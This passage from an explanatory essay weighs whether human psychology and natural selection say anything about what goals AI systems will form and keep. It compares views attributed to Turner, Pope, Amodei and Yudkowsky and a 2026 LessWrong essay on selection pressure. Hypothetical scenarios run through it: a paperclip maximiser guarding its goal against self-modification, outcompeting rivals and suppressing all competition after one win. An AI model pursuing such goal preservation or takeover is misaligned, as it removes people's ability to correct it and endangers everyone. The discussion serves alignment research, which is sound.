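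Critics reply that some of the processes that make people care about each other might not work in a much more powerful mind. Most people have roughly similar power and need each other's cooperation, so they learn to compromise. Someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent might never have learned to. People also tend to treat animals, which have much less power, much worse than they treat each other. Turner and Pope's supporters point out that some people care deeply about animals.

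Turner and Pope's case is strongest for evidence about how goals form and operate. The finding that a familiar chess solution draws a player's eyes away from a better one, for example, describes a process that could occur in any mind that uses past successes to direct its attention. Researchers could look for the same process in an AI model without assuming that the model resembles a person in other ways. The case is weaker for correlations, such as the one between grit and intelligence, because they describe particular populations.

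Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also argues that people should compare AI training with learning during a lifetime instead of with evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies, and evolution only slightly changes the traits of the next generation, whereas AI training has no such interruption.

On this view, research on how passions develop may be more relevant to AI than research on the drives that evolution gave people. If people can become obsessive when approval depends on an activity, it would be worth testing whether some training rewards produce narrower motivation than others. The parallel is loose, though, because an AI may have no self-esteem or need for approval.

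Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes people a better guide to them than to an arbitrary mind. This is part of Amodei's reason for expecting humanlike motives. Yudkowsky thinks the resemblance is nowhere near enough, and compares it to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys that typed letters in the proportions and combinations found in English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys that hit keys at random, but their chance would still be practically zero. The comparison assumes that human values are as specific as the text of a play. If a much wider range of motives would be good enough, even a rough resemblance to people could help a great deal.

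### Selection pressure on goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong essay from April 2026, uses people as evidence for a different conclusion, that a self-improving AI should not be expected to stay bound to a crude goal it picked up in training. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, but argues that competition will favour minds that value intelligence and keeping their options open.

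According to the essay, a crude goal puts an AI at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its understanding of physics changes. It might have to decide, for instance, whether a bent wire ten atoms thick counts. It also has to reject improvements to itself that would weaken its commitment to paperclips, and to compete with rivals that pursue capability for its own sake. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument, comparing an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which the slightest disturbance will eventually knock over and nothing will stand up again.

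How much this matters depends on how large the disadvantage is and how long the competition lasts. Suppose two AI systems start out equal, but devotion to paperclips slows one's growth, so that its size relative to its rival shrinks by a fraction c each year. After t years, its relative size is (1 − c)^t. If c is 1%, it will be half the size of its rival after 69 years and almost negligible after a thousand. If c is one in a million, it will take about 693,000 years to fall to half.

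A patient paperclip maximiser could keep c very low. It would devote almost no resources to paperclips while it had rivals, and would do the same research and gather the same resources as an AI that valued research and resources for their own sake. The essay accepts that an agent can use intelligence without valuing it for its own sake, but questions whether such an agent's goal would survive repeated changes in its understanding of the world.

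The essay treats a permanent winner as the strongest objection. An AI with a crude goal might only need to win once, after which it could suppress all competition. The essay argues that staying in control would still require intelligence, because the winner would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and anticipate new threats. In a later discussion, its author adds that Rome and the British Empire also dominated their worlds for a time and then declined. But emperors died and their successors had different aims, whereas an AI might be able to copy its goals exactly.

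A commenter questions whether competition favours intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it. Small, simple AI systems that copied themselves quickly might likewise outcompete a few very clever ones. The author answers that ants are not competing with people for control of the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Other critics say the essay attacks a claim few people make. They read the orthogonality thesis as a statement about which minds someone could design, and agree that competition makes some goals more likely than others.

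The essay's human evidence is that people's goals have outgrown the drives evolution gave them. People use birth control, build monasteries and devote themselves to abstract mathematics. In its example, an urge to explore the next valley has become a project to map radiation left over from the early universe. The usual reply is that such projects are old drives for status and exploration in a new setting. The essay counts this as support, arguing that intelligence has changed what the drives aim at. But the same projects could equally show an old goal pursued by new methods, as when an ambitious person who would once have wanted more cattle wants a Nobel Prize.

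The author lists several findings that would count against the essay, including evidence that reflective thinking does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people. The closest human data are mixed. More intelligent people tend to be more interested in ideas. This fits the idea that capable minds come to value thinking for its own sake, but people may also simply enjoy what they are good at. Persistence is almost unrelated to intelligence, so there is no sign that more intelligent people drop their goals sooner. Neither questionnaire measures whether a goal is narrow or whether the person has questioned it. A better test would be to follow people with one narrow ambition, such as owning every stamp a country has issued, and see whether those who think hardest about why they want it are the most likely to give it up.
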